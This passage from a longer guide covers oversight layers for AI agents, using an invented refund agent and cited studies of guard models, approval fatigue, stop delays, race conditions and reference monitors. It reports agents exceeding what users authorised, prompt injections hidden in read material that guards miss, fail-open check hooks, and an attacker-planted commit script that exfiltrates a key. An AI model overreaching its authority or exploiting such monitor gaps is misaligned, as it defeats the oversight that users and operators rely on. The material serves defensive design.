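The paper calls this step "escalation", but no person takes part, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people decide. The method also works only when there is a nearest permitted value, as there is for a price but not for a refund to the wrong customer. The shop's layer could cut a $120 refund to $100 to avoid an unapproved payment, but if the shop owes the customer $120, that leaves $20 unpaid.

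Shi and colleagues concede that the buyers only approximate real people and that the test covers one kind of negotiation, in which only the seller was controlled. The uncontrolled seller did slightly better in markets where the buyer's limit was close to the seller's minimum. The researchers also did not test a buyer who works out the rule and holds every offer at exactly $90. All 50 buyers were difficult or hostile, so the headline figures do not include a false-alarm rate for ordinary customers.

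### Putting questions to a model

JevAct, the decision gate in *Think Before You Act*, splits each decision between code and a model. Before an agent changes any data, code checks the facts in tool results, such as dates and amounts. A model called Kev then answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation. Kev gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so it acts only when Kev's confidence is high.

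If the code or the answers show a problem, the gate discards the proposal and sends the agent the reason. The agent may revise twice, and its next proposal after that runs unchecked. The designers chose this so that the gate cannot block an agent forever. JevAct therefore improves an agent's decisions but can still let a forbidden call run, so a shop would need a different rule for payments once the agent has used its revisions.

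The researchers compared agents with and without the gate, running each task three times and counting it as a success only if all three runs succeeded. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by 16.9 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and a further check uses Kev to find untried troubleshooting steps. These results show that a model can follow a long conversation well enough to be useful, but they concern persistence more than harm. On the airline tasks, which test whether an agent follows policy when it changes bookings, four agents improved and two got worse.

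In a single trial of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50.0% without the gate, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68.0% with code alone and 72.0% with both. Each task is worth two percentage points, so adding Kev's questions to the code gained about two tasks. Sending back every change once, whether right or wrong, did not help GPT-4.1, but random objections helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did. Some of the apparent benefit of a checker's judgement may therefore come from giving the agent a second attempt.

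Kev cost at most $0.0017 per airline task, compared with up to $0.0231 for GPT-4.1, which answered the same questions with similar results. However, the paper reports that the telecom gain disappeared when a different LLM played the customers. Also, of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled sample, 42 passed all of the gate's questions, because the questions were based on the policy rather than on what the user wanted. For example, an agent can follow the policy and still cancel the wrong one of two eligible bookings.

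### How often guard models are wrong

A builder needs to know a checker's miss rate (the share of harmful actions it allows) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks), because task success does not show how many harmful actions the checker lets through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a classifier that replaces human approval in the company's coding agent. A fast first stage, which blocks anything doubtful, missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage reasons about the actions the first flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The harmful actions came from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help.

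The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, nine of which were missed, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the shared history of the code.

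Other tests produced very different numbers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used deliberately vague instructions for jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting services. *OSGuard* (2026) tests guards, including a specialised one called DeAction, on agents that operate a computer.

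| Guard | Harmful actions in the test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, strengthened (Anthropic) | Synthetic attacks by Apollo | 7% | Not given |
| Auto mode (BestHub) | 142 actions on vague tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% of 111 actions |
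| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt (*OSGuard*) | Unsafe computer actions | 52% | Not given |
| DeAction (*OSGuard*) | Unsafe computer actions | 79% | Not given |

The 81% comes from a test built to be hard, in which another Claude model labelled the actions and people verified some of the labels. The test still exposed a weakness in auto mode's fixed rules, which let certain actions, such as edits to files inside the project, through without consulting the classifier. Judging from the published counts, 51 of the 115 missed actions took this route. A better classifier would not have caught any of them, because the rules wrongly treated them as harmless.

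A guard's score also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge single tool calls before execution. GPT-5.4 was right 93.9% of the time on one test set and 68.8% on another. Qwen3-Guard, which screens chat text, averaged 75.6% accuracy across the two sets but caught none of the unsafe calls in one of them. Most calls in that set were safe, so a guard could approve every call and still be right about most of them.

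*ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guards recognise a harmful call when a malicious user asks for it, but do much worse when the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads. Many also flag harmless calls once such an instruction appears anywhere in the history, because they react to the presence of an attack without checking whether the particular call serves it.

Training can reduce the problem. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of runs that were identical until the risky step, along with harmless uses of the same tools, so that a guard could not simply learn to distrust a tool. During training, they gave more weight to safe or unsafe runs, depending on which the guard was judging less accurately. The resulting small model reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average compared with no guard, while ordinary task completion fell by 2.8 points.

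*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that its guardrail had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and rescued 19.9% of failed runs. The other four-fifths still failed, so a low false-positive rate alone is little evidence of protection.

### Mostly false alarms

Test sets contain plenty of harmful actions because researchers put them there. In ordinary use they are rare, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A checker catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

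- Real alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 209.3 ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alerts are false. If a person spends two minutes on each, the 209 alerts take about seven hours, which is one employee's working day. These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what matters:

| Checker | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time |
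|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 7 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 210 | 4.7% | 7 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 49 | 19% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%, but sees only 1,000 calls | 29 | 32% | 1 hour |

Catching more harmful calls barely changes the reviewer's workload. Reducing false alarms cuts it a lot, as does sending fewer calls to the checker. In the last row, fixed rules have already settled 9,000 plainly harmless calls, such as a customer's agent reading that customer's own order.

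That row assumes that all ten harmful calls are among the 1,000 that remain, but the stress test of auto mode shows that this can't be taken for granted. It also assumes that the error rates stay the same, although the remaining calls are the harder ones. A builder should therefore measure the checker on the calls that will reach it.

Not every alert has to reach a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs just one more attempt. This works well for code, but in the shop the agent may respond to a wrongly blocked refund by refusing the customer, so the layer has to pass such cases to a person.

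### Approving without reading

Seven hours of mostly false alarms would be tolerable if reviewers stayed alert, but people tend to stop paying attention after too many requests, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer who saw every call in the example above would approve 99.9% of them.

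Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

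Anthropic designed the study around its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. People working with a real production database might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

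Many users avoid the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to allow almost anything. An earlier Anthropic study, cited in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that even new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. An auditor who finds a human approval step in a diagram should therefore check how many sessions use it.

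People refuse more often when they have something substantial to judge. The same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users judge them by what they want, which they know better than any classifier.

Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement or other evidence. A reviewer may approve a bad refund because the checker marked it "low risk", or never look at a case the checker did not flag. The study of paid testers does not measure this bias, because the testers saw no recommendation from a checker. A cautious shop can still have the manager record a decision before the layer shows its own.

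The agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer in the same way, so the manager should see the order and its payments before the agent's reasons. Suppose the invented agent asks for $140 with the note "Customer confirmed that the parcel arrived broken; refund due under the damage policy". The note is plausible, and a manager who sees nothing else can't tell that it is wrong. But the order record shows that the parcel is still in transit, and the customer has only asked where it is. A manager who saw the record or the customer's message would spot the mistake in seconds, because the agent wrote only the note.

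Anthropic applies this principle to its classifier. Software removes the agent's own text and the results of its tools, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page never reach it. Adding the removed material made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. However, without the tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job's name in a search or made it up. In the shop, code can check the order against the shop's own database.

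### Combining the three

The shop can use all three deciders in order of cost, so that each receives only what the previous one could not settle.

1. **Let fixed rules settle what the records can settle.** A rule can allow a call, refuse it or pass it on. A call to read_order for the customer's own order goes ahead. A refund that would take an order past $100 goes straight to the manager, because no reading of the conversation can change the limit. The shop should count right and wrong blocks for each rule separately, or a rule like the baggage gate will hide behind a good average.

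2. **Ask a model narrow questions about the rest.** For a refund within the limit, the layer asks whether the customer requested it and has not withdrawn the request, and whether the reason given falls under the written policy. The model gets the customer's messages and the order record, without the agent's account. A confident "yes" to both lets the refund go ahead, and a confident "no" sends the proposal back to the agent with the reason. JevAct lets uncertain answers pass, but a shop that may never recover the money should send them to a person. The model can stop a call that the rules permit, but it can never permit one that they forbid.

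3. **Fit the queue to the people.** If the manager has an hour a day and needs two minutes per case, the shop can send about 30. If more arrive, the shop should first look for a rule that is too broad or a question that the model answers badly. If the queue is still too long, the shop needs more reviewers or an agent that may do less. Otherwise the manager will clear the backlog by approving it.

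4. **Send people decisions that need them.** These are payments above the limit, cases that the policy does not cover, and disputes over what the shop promised. The $300 table belongs here. The manager must be able to choose something other than yes or no, such as asking for a photograph.

5. **Limit what each approval covers.** OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature in which a separate agent reviews risky actions, and a user can override a refusal. The override applies to one exact action, for one retry, and the reviewing agent can still refuse if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of denial. The manager's approval of $300 should lapse after one payment too.

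Coding agents already use much of this arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent in Codex that sees only actions that would cross a set boundary. Work inside the boundary needs no approval.

The shop should also decide in advance what happens when the deciders disagree. If the manager keeps approving refunds that the model rejected, either the model is applying the policy wrongly or the manager is approving requests without reading them. To find out which, the shop can have a second person judge a sample of those cases from the order records alone, without seeing either verdict.

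## Making decisions in time

Spending an hour on the refund for the $300 table costs the shop nothing, because no money is paid until the manager decides. But if the agent keeps paying refunds while the manager spends an hour deciding whether to stop it, even the right decision may come too late to help.

### The time budget

Responding to a harmful action takes three steps: detecting it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Together they must take less time than the harm needs to become irreversible:

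detection + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

The left-hand side is the loop delay, including all its lags. For a single refund, the right-hand side is the time until the shop can no longer cancel the payment. A long run of refunds has no single cutoff, because the loss grows with each one. The shop therefore has to decide how much loss it can tolerate and work out how quickly the agent could cause it.

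Suppose fraudsters find a story that always gets the invented refund agent to issue a refund. They use it on many different orders and never ask for more than $100, so the layer's check on each order's total lets every refund through. Only a separate monitor that looks for patterns across orders can detect the fraud. In this example, also with invented figures, the agent issues one refund every 20 seconds. The monitor reports after 30 minutes, a person takes 10 minutes to decide, and the stop takes 1 minute to work.

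- Loop delay: 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 minutes, or 2,460 seconds
- Refunds in that time: 2,460 ÷ 20 = 123
- Largest possible loss: 123 × $100 = $12,300

The actual loss will be smaller if some of the refunds are genuine, but fraudsters who know the limit will claim the full amount.

If the shop tolerates a loss of $1,000, it can afford ten such refunds, so the whole loop has 200 seconds. The person alone takes 600, so even an instant monitor would not be enough. The shop has to change something else:

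| Change | Effect on the sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let software pause refunds, and have the person decide afterwards | A report within 120 seconds, an automatic decision in 1 and a stop in 60 make 181 seconds, or 9 refunds and $900 | Each false alarm delays about 30 refunds while the person decides |
| Slow the agent down | One refund every 246 seconds means 10 refunds in 41 minutes | The agent handles fewer than 15 refunds an hour instead of 180 |
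| Cap the total | The layer holds any refund that would take the last 41 minutes' total past $1,000 | A busy afternoon can reach the cap without any fraud |
| Delay the payments | Each refund waits an hour before the money leaves, and a stop cancels the queue | Customers get their money an hour later |

The last option, delaying the refund, looks least disruptive for this shop. Banks often take days to return money, so few customers would notice another hour, and the slow loop would then fit within the time budget. Delay is a poor choice for actions that lose their value quickly, such as blocking a stolen card.

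### A stop that comes after the damage

The generic AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has the same problem with its coding agent. One of the unsafe control actions in the analysis is a stop command from the safety and security team that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. The analysts highlight two possible causes. The company's procedures may delay the decision for too long, or evidence may sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches the team. The company can fix the first by authorising the team in advance to stop the agent, but that won't help if the team hasn't heard about the problem.

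Another cause, given in an appendix, is that automated systems may pick up the harmful output before the stop arrives. Stopping the agent does not stop code that other software is already running.

The analysts assume that human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction, a figure they take from OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026). They say OpenAI also reports there that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, so monitoring can cover nearly all traffic and still involve a long delay. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.77 seconds between two dependent tool calls by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that pace, an agent would make about 1,000 calls in 30 minutes.

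The delay could also be longer than 30 minutes. The analysts say in one place that the 30 minutes run from the end of an interaction, and in another that they run from detection. They also assume that some agents work alone for hours or a whole day. If the clock starts only when such a session ends, a reviewer might not see an action from its first minute until the next day. An auditor should therefore ask which events start and stop the clock. In this case it stops at review, and the company still has to decide and act after that. A reviewer may also approve the agent's code for the shared codebase before the monitor's risk score arrives.

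One hazard in the analysis is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene. One constraint requires the oversight delay to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed, so a company cannot check it as written. The exposure sum gives the company a version it can check. Another, more practical constraint requires the system to detect when the agent is outpacing oversight, then slow the agent or hold its output until oversight catches up, as in the second and fourth rows of the table.

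Carrying out a stop also takes time. In Jin's program for running agents, a cancellation reaches only the tools that support it. A builder should measure how long a stop takes during the slowest tool call, because a measurement taken between calls will understate the usual delay.

### Holding an action or watching it

A blocking check holds an action until a person or program decides whether to allow it. A monitor examines the action while it runs or afterwards. Software for building agents often offers both, and the default may not suit an action such as a payment. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, checks on the user's input run alongside the agent by default. OpenAI warns in the documentation that the agent may already have run tools by the time such a check raises an alarm. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly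 or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. The guide also describes how to pause a run until a person approves or rejects an individual tool call.

A more precise rule, based on the time budget, is that an action needs a blocking check if its harm could become irreversible before the monitoring loop responds. In the shop, issue_refund needs one if the money leaves immediately. The send_email action also needs one, because nobody can recall a message that has reached the wrong customer. Using read_order on the current customer's own order needs only monitoring, because it changes nothing and reveals nothing new to that customer.

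The monitor is still needed alongside blocking checks. Each of the fraudsters' refunds looks acceptable on its own, so a check that reviews one refund at a time has no basis for refusing it. The monitor can detect that forty customers told the same story in an hour, and the one-hour payment queue lets it act before the money leaves.

### How long the deciders take

Blocking checks have a reputation for slowing agents down, but measurements suggest that this depends almost entirely on who or what decides.

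| Decider | Delay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Microseconds | The gate that Yu and colleagues compile from written policies |
| Condition inside a database write | Medians of 0.10 to 0.68 milliseconds | Tests on a local PostgreSQL database, described below |
| Model that reads the whole conversation | 74% more time per simulated conversation | A reimplementation by Yu and colleagues of a rival system, PolicyGuard |
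| Person | Not measured | These works either simulate the approval time or report the delay of a whole monitoring pipeline |

The 74% is striking because the model checked only 347 calls in 250 conversations, about 1.4 in each. It processed the full dialogue every time. The refund agent's model would take less time because it is given only a short extract, and only for cases that fixed rules do not decide.

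*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* predicts that policy checks will add little to the time an agent's own model takes, even with a few hundred policies, because the work grows only in proportion to their number. In its design, checks that depend only on the agent, such as whether its definition has changed, run when a company registers the agent, before any task starts.

For the refund agent, even a slow database check would take less than a thousandth of the 20 seconds between refunds. The shop most needs to time the human decision, which it can do from its own logs. Its time budget should allow for a slow decision rather than an average one, because an average of ten minutes may hide an alert that arrived at three in the morning and waited until nine.

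### The gap between check and use

A check can also be fast, correct and useless if the facts change before the action. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its agent, and a customer with one broken lamp writes through both the website and the phone app. Each copy proposes an $80 refund on the same order:

| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The layer reads the total | | $0 |
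| 2 | | The layer reads the total | $0 |
| 3 | $80 is within the limit, so the layer allows it | | $80 |
| 4 | | $80 is within the limit, so the layer allows it | $160 |

The rule that adds up paid and allowed refunds does not prevent this, because the layer reads the total in one step and updates it in another, and both reads happen before either update. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It affected ordinary software long before agents, but agents make it worse because a model may take seconds to act on a fact after reading it.

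Lilienthal and Hong made the first dedicated study of the flaw in LLM agents. Of the 66 AgentDojo tasks they examined by hand, 56 contained a fact that could change between the check and the action. They tried three defences together: rewriting the user's request, watching for risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into one tool. The share of runs that contained the flaw fell only from 12% to 8%. Fusing cut the gap between the calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds because the model no longer ran between them. The shorter gap makes a collision less likely, but two copies that act at the same instant can still collide.

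*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, places only two papers in this category. The second found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans an action but before it clicks.

In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) calls the result "stale authorization" and names refunds among the actions at risk. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a team budget that had room for 50. With a plain check before each transfer, about 80 went through on average. Cedar, an established policy engine, did no better when the software gave it the current total along with each request. The transfers took money from different accounts and conflicted only through the shared budget, so a database that checked only for two changes to the same account would not detect the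 conflict.

### Locks, reservations and rechecking

A lock makes the second request wait until the layer has finished with the first. The layer does not need to hold it throughout the payment. It only has to read the total, decide and record the new amount before another request can read it:

```
lock the record of this order
    total = paid(order) + allowed_but_unpaid(order) + amount
    if amount > 0 and total is known and total <= 100:
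        add amount to allowed_but_unpaid(order)
        decision = allow
    else:
        decision = escalate
unlock the record
```

Copy B now reads a total of $80, adds its own $80 and goes to the manager. The lock covers one order, so refunds on other orders continue. Peng measured the benefit of narrow locks with a system called MasuGate. When each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of work, the system handled 52.7 transfers a second with a single lock for everything and 86.4 with a separate lock for each budget. When the work took no time, the single lock was slightly faster, so a small shop could start with a single lock.

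The line that adds the amount creates a reservation, which sets money aside before the payment. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step for the same reason. It releases a reservation only if nobody signed the payment. The agent could still send a signed payment, so that money stays counted. Similarly, the shop counts an allowed refund until the payment system reports a failure.

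*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds protection against changed conditions and repeated requests. Each reservation covers one exact action, once, and lapses if the policy or a relevant fact changes before the action runs. For example, if the manager lowers the limit to $50 while an $80 refund is waiting, the layer must check the refund again. For an exact retry, the system returns the original receipt instead of paying again. It denies a retry that uses the same identifier with different details.

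The third remedy is to recheck the facts in the same database operation as the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on 16 kinds of infrastructure task, such as deleting a file or granting access. They made another program change the data just before the write. A separate check shortly before the write let through unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same share as with no check. Each guard inside the write let through none in 3,520 trials.

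However, the guards differed greatly in how many harmless writes they blocked. One guard refused the write if anything in the system had changed, and blocked all 1,600 harmless cases. Another checked only whether the record's version number had changed, and blocked 80%. The best guard tested the conditions that made the action safe, such as "validation passed", and blocked none. For the shop, a new delivery note on an order should not block a refund, but another refund on the same order might.

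Two results show the limits of rechecking. Zheng and colleagues tested five extra hazards outside the guard's stated conditions, and the guard missed all five. A version check also became unreliable when the agent supplied the version number. One small model often wrote a number it had not seen, and unsafe writes followed in 14.7% of its decisions. The layer should instead use the number it recorded when it served the data.

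A refund adds another difficulty because the shop's database and the payment company's system usually can't complete one shared operation. Peng leaves a full protocol to future work but outlines the steps: reserve the money, call the outside service with an identifier that makes a retry safe, then settle the reservation when the outcome is known. The pseudocode above implements the first step.

### Approvals that go out of date

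When a person has to approve an action, the time between checking the order and acting on the decision grows from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a manager is considering a $140 refund on an order with no earlier refunds. Before the manager answers, another copy of the agent refunds $80 on the same order. The manager then approves the $140 without knowing that it will bring the order's total refunds to $220.

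Peng compared ways of handling this in a test where one transfer waited a simulated second for approval. During the wait, 16 unrelated transfers arrived, along with another that needed the same budget. Locking everything preserved the approval but stopped all 16 unrelated transfers. Rechecking after the approval let the 16 proceed, but the competing transfer had already spent the budget, so the approved transfer failed. A reservation kept the money for the approved transfer, let the 16 proceed and refused the competing transfer at once.

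The shop should therefore count the $140 as reserved while the manager decides. The $80 request then also goes to the manager, who can see that both requests concern the same lamp. Reservations need an expiry time, or a forgotten case will block every later refund on its order. Once a reservation expires, the layer has to check again before it acts on the approval.

### When the checker does not answer

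A checker can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The layer must then allow the action, refuse it or hold it, and if nobody chooses which, the software's default applies. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, developers can attach a script that checks each tool call. The script blocks the call if it ends with error code 2, but after any other error code the call goes ahead. Many programs end with code 1 when they crash, so a check that crashes this way lets through the actions it was meant to stop. Third-party notes by Armadillo describe the same behaviour for network checks that time out.

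Allowing the action when the checker fails makes sense for a script that tidies up code. For payments, it gives attackers a reason to make the checker fail, perhaps by sending a message too long for the model to read in time. Refusing protects the money better, but an hour's outage would then turn away every customer with a valid claim. Holding the payment keeps both options open if someone eventually reviews the case.

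The shop can choose separately for each tool:

| Tool | If the checker does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read_order, for the current customer's order | Allow, and log the missing check | The call changes nothing |
| issue_refund | Hold with the amount reserved, and pass the case to the manager after five minutes | A short wait costs little, and a wrong payment may be final |
| send_email | Refuse, and let the agent write again later | A message held for an hour may no longer be true |

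The layer must also discard late answers, such as an "allow" from the checker that arrives after the manager has rejected the refund. It can do so reliably only if every answer carries its request's identifier and the layer has marked that request as closed.

### Acting too early and restarting too soon

A layer under time pressure may act before it has the facts. For example, it might allow a refund for a returned lamp before the warehouse has scanned the parcel. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists a similar error for stops, in which an engineer kills the agent before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding. The stop can itself do damage if it interrupts a task between a destructive step and the step that would have repaired it. In the shop, the agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way and then be stopped before it calls issue_refund,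 leaving the customer waiting for money that nobody has sent.

The shop can avoid much of this by doing the urgent part of a stop first. The layer can refuse new refunds immediately, since every refund already passes through it, and then hand the open cases to a person. An early pause like this is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than shutting the agent down for good.

Lifting the pause too soon is a separate mistake. The paper's table of unsafe actions does not list it, but the paper's constraints for recovery after a loss are useful here. Before an agent that has outrun its oversight may resume, the company must audit everything it did during that time, repair the harm and change the system so that the gap cannot recur.

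The refund agent's pause needs to last at least as long as the monitor's 30-minute reporting delay. The agent stopped at minute 41, so findings on its last refunds arrive at minute 71. A manager who restarts it at minute 50 because no new alerts have come in has seen reports only on refunds made before minute 20. Waiting until minute 71 gives the manager the remaining reports, but it does not shorten the loop. If the agent restarts with the same monitor, the same ten-minute decision and no cap or payment queue, the next successful story could again cost the shop up to $12,300.

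## Giving the layer enough authority, and limiting it

The calculation for the fraud case allowed one minute for a stop to take effect. It assumed that the manager is allowed to order the stop without asking anyone and that the order ends the payments, and either assumption could be false on its own.

### Power without the right, and the right without power

Suppose the example shop's monitor can pause refunds by itself, but the sales department, which owns the agent, lets it send only alerts. The monitor is then technically able to prevent a loss but isn't authorized to. The shop can fix this with a written decision that gives the monitor that authority.

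Someone may have the authority to stop an agent but not the ability. This is harder to notice than the reverse because the documents granting the authority look complete. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as if each were an operating system. In one of them, a stop command reported success while the process it should have ended kept running. The false report may keep the person using the command from finding out that it failed. The fix has to be made in the software rather than in a policy document, by connecting the command to the actual process and anything that process has started.

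### Eight control actions

The table lists what the layer can do to the invented refund agent when it doesn't simply allow a call, roughly in order of force.

| Control action | In the shop | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Lower the amount, if the shop owes no more than the lower figure | A nearby value that is both permitted and right |
| Refuse | Do not run the call | Control of every route to the tool, and a reason the agent can use |
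| Escalate | Hold the call for the manager | Someone on duty with the time, the facts and the right to decide |
| Narrow permissions | Leave read_order and withdraw issue_refund | Software that reads the permissions afresh at every call |
| Pause | Start no new calls and keep the open cases | A place to keep the cases, and a person whose job is to end the pause |
| Revoke credentials | Make the agent's keys useless | A list of every key, and services that check whether a key is still valid |
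| Roll back | Undo what the agent has done | A record of each step, and effects that are still within reach |
| Stop | End the agent and everything it started | A hold on the real processes, and a safe point at which to leave the work |

The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) works out what state a call would produce before running it. If that state breaks the policy, the monitor refuses the call, discards the state and returns a structured explanation to the agent.

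Limiting an agent's authority works best when its permissions expire by default, so that nobody has to remember to revoke them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system that turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate and cuts the agent's list of tools to match. The limits also have to apply to any helper agents. In all 45 relevant runs by Li and colleagues, a helper could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could.

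Rollback is the least dependable item on the list. Software can restore an old version of a file, but it can't unsend an e-mail, and Li and colleagues list how to define rollback for effects outside the agent's sandbox as an unsolved problem. The shop can only compensate for such effects, by sending a correction or asking for the money back. These new actions carry their own risks, so the layer should check them too.

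### Why two responses are too few

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety explains why a layer needs more than "allow" and "refuse". By variety he meant the number of distinct possibilities. A regulator faces a number of different cases and has a number of different responses, and if it has too few responses, it can't bring every case to the same good outcome. Four invented requests show the problem:

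| Case | If the layer allows it | If the layer refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop owes $40, within the limit | Settled correctly | The customer goes unpaid |
| The customer has withdrawn the request | A needless payment | Settled correctly |
| A leaking parcel ruined a $300 table | A payment that nobody has judged | A claim dismissed unheard |
| An earlier refund on the order has an unknown result | A possible double payment | A customer turned away because of the shop's own delay |

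Ashby's count applies when the same response leads to a different outcome in each case, as it does in both columns here. Then:

number of outcomes ≥ number of cases ÷ number of responses = 4 ÷ 2 = 2

The four cases carry two bits of variety and the two responses carry one, which leaves at least one bit in the outcomes. The shop wants all four cases settled correctly, and no rule for choosing between two responses can achieve that. Escalating would settle the third case, and holding the payment until the result is known would settle the fourth.

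The law sets only the minimum number of responses a layer needs. A layer with eight responses still has to identify which case it is handling, and adding a useless response doesn't help. A layer that can only allow or refuse can also get some variety from the agent, because the agent may make a better proposal when a refusal includes a reason. That doesn't help with the ruined table, because the agent has no authority to decide what the shop owes.

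*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes the same limit in computer security. In its example, a coding agent follows a setup guide written by an attacker, which has it install a script that runs at every commit (each time the agent saves a version of the code). Honest projects install such scripts too, and the two cases look the same at the moment of the request. Refusing all such scripts therefore breaks ordinary work, while allowing them all lets the attack in.

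Their monitor therefore has a third response, which is to defer the change by applying it to a copy that only the agent can see and letting the agent carry on. When the script later tries to send out a private key, a fixed policy blocks the transfer, and a model that reviews deferred actions discards the script because of that attempt.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection (82.7%). A strict version that refused any action the policy couldn't approve stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much waiting helped, because the full version also used the reviewing model's judgement.

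Deferral has limits in the shop as well. If the layer holds a refund but tells the agent that it went through, the agent may e-mail the customer to say so, and the layer would have to hold that e-mail too. When the agent needs a real response before it can continue, such as when it fetches a web page, Hempel and colleagues have the monitor decide before the request goes out.

### The reference monitor

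Giving the layer a wide choice of responses doesn't help if the agent can act without going through it. Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the advice of an expert panel, which worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access and the ability to run programs. An AI agent following an attacker's planted instructions is in much the same position.

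The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

- **It must be tamper-proof.** A user who can alter the check can make it approve anything.
- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
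- **It must be small enough to verify.** Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system switched that check off while working on the user's behalf, so the check wasn't always invoked. The operating system itself was also unsuitable as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

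Agent platforms have trouble with all three. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 65 missing and only 11 fully present. They based most of these judgements on documentation and published research, but tested 25 of the mechanisms on the three coding agents.

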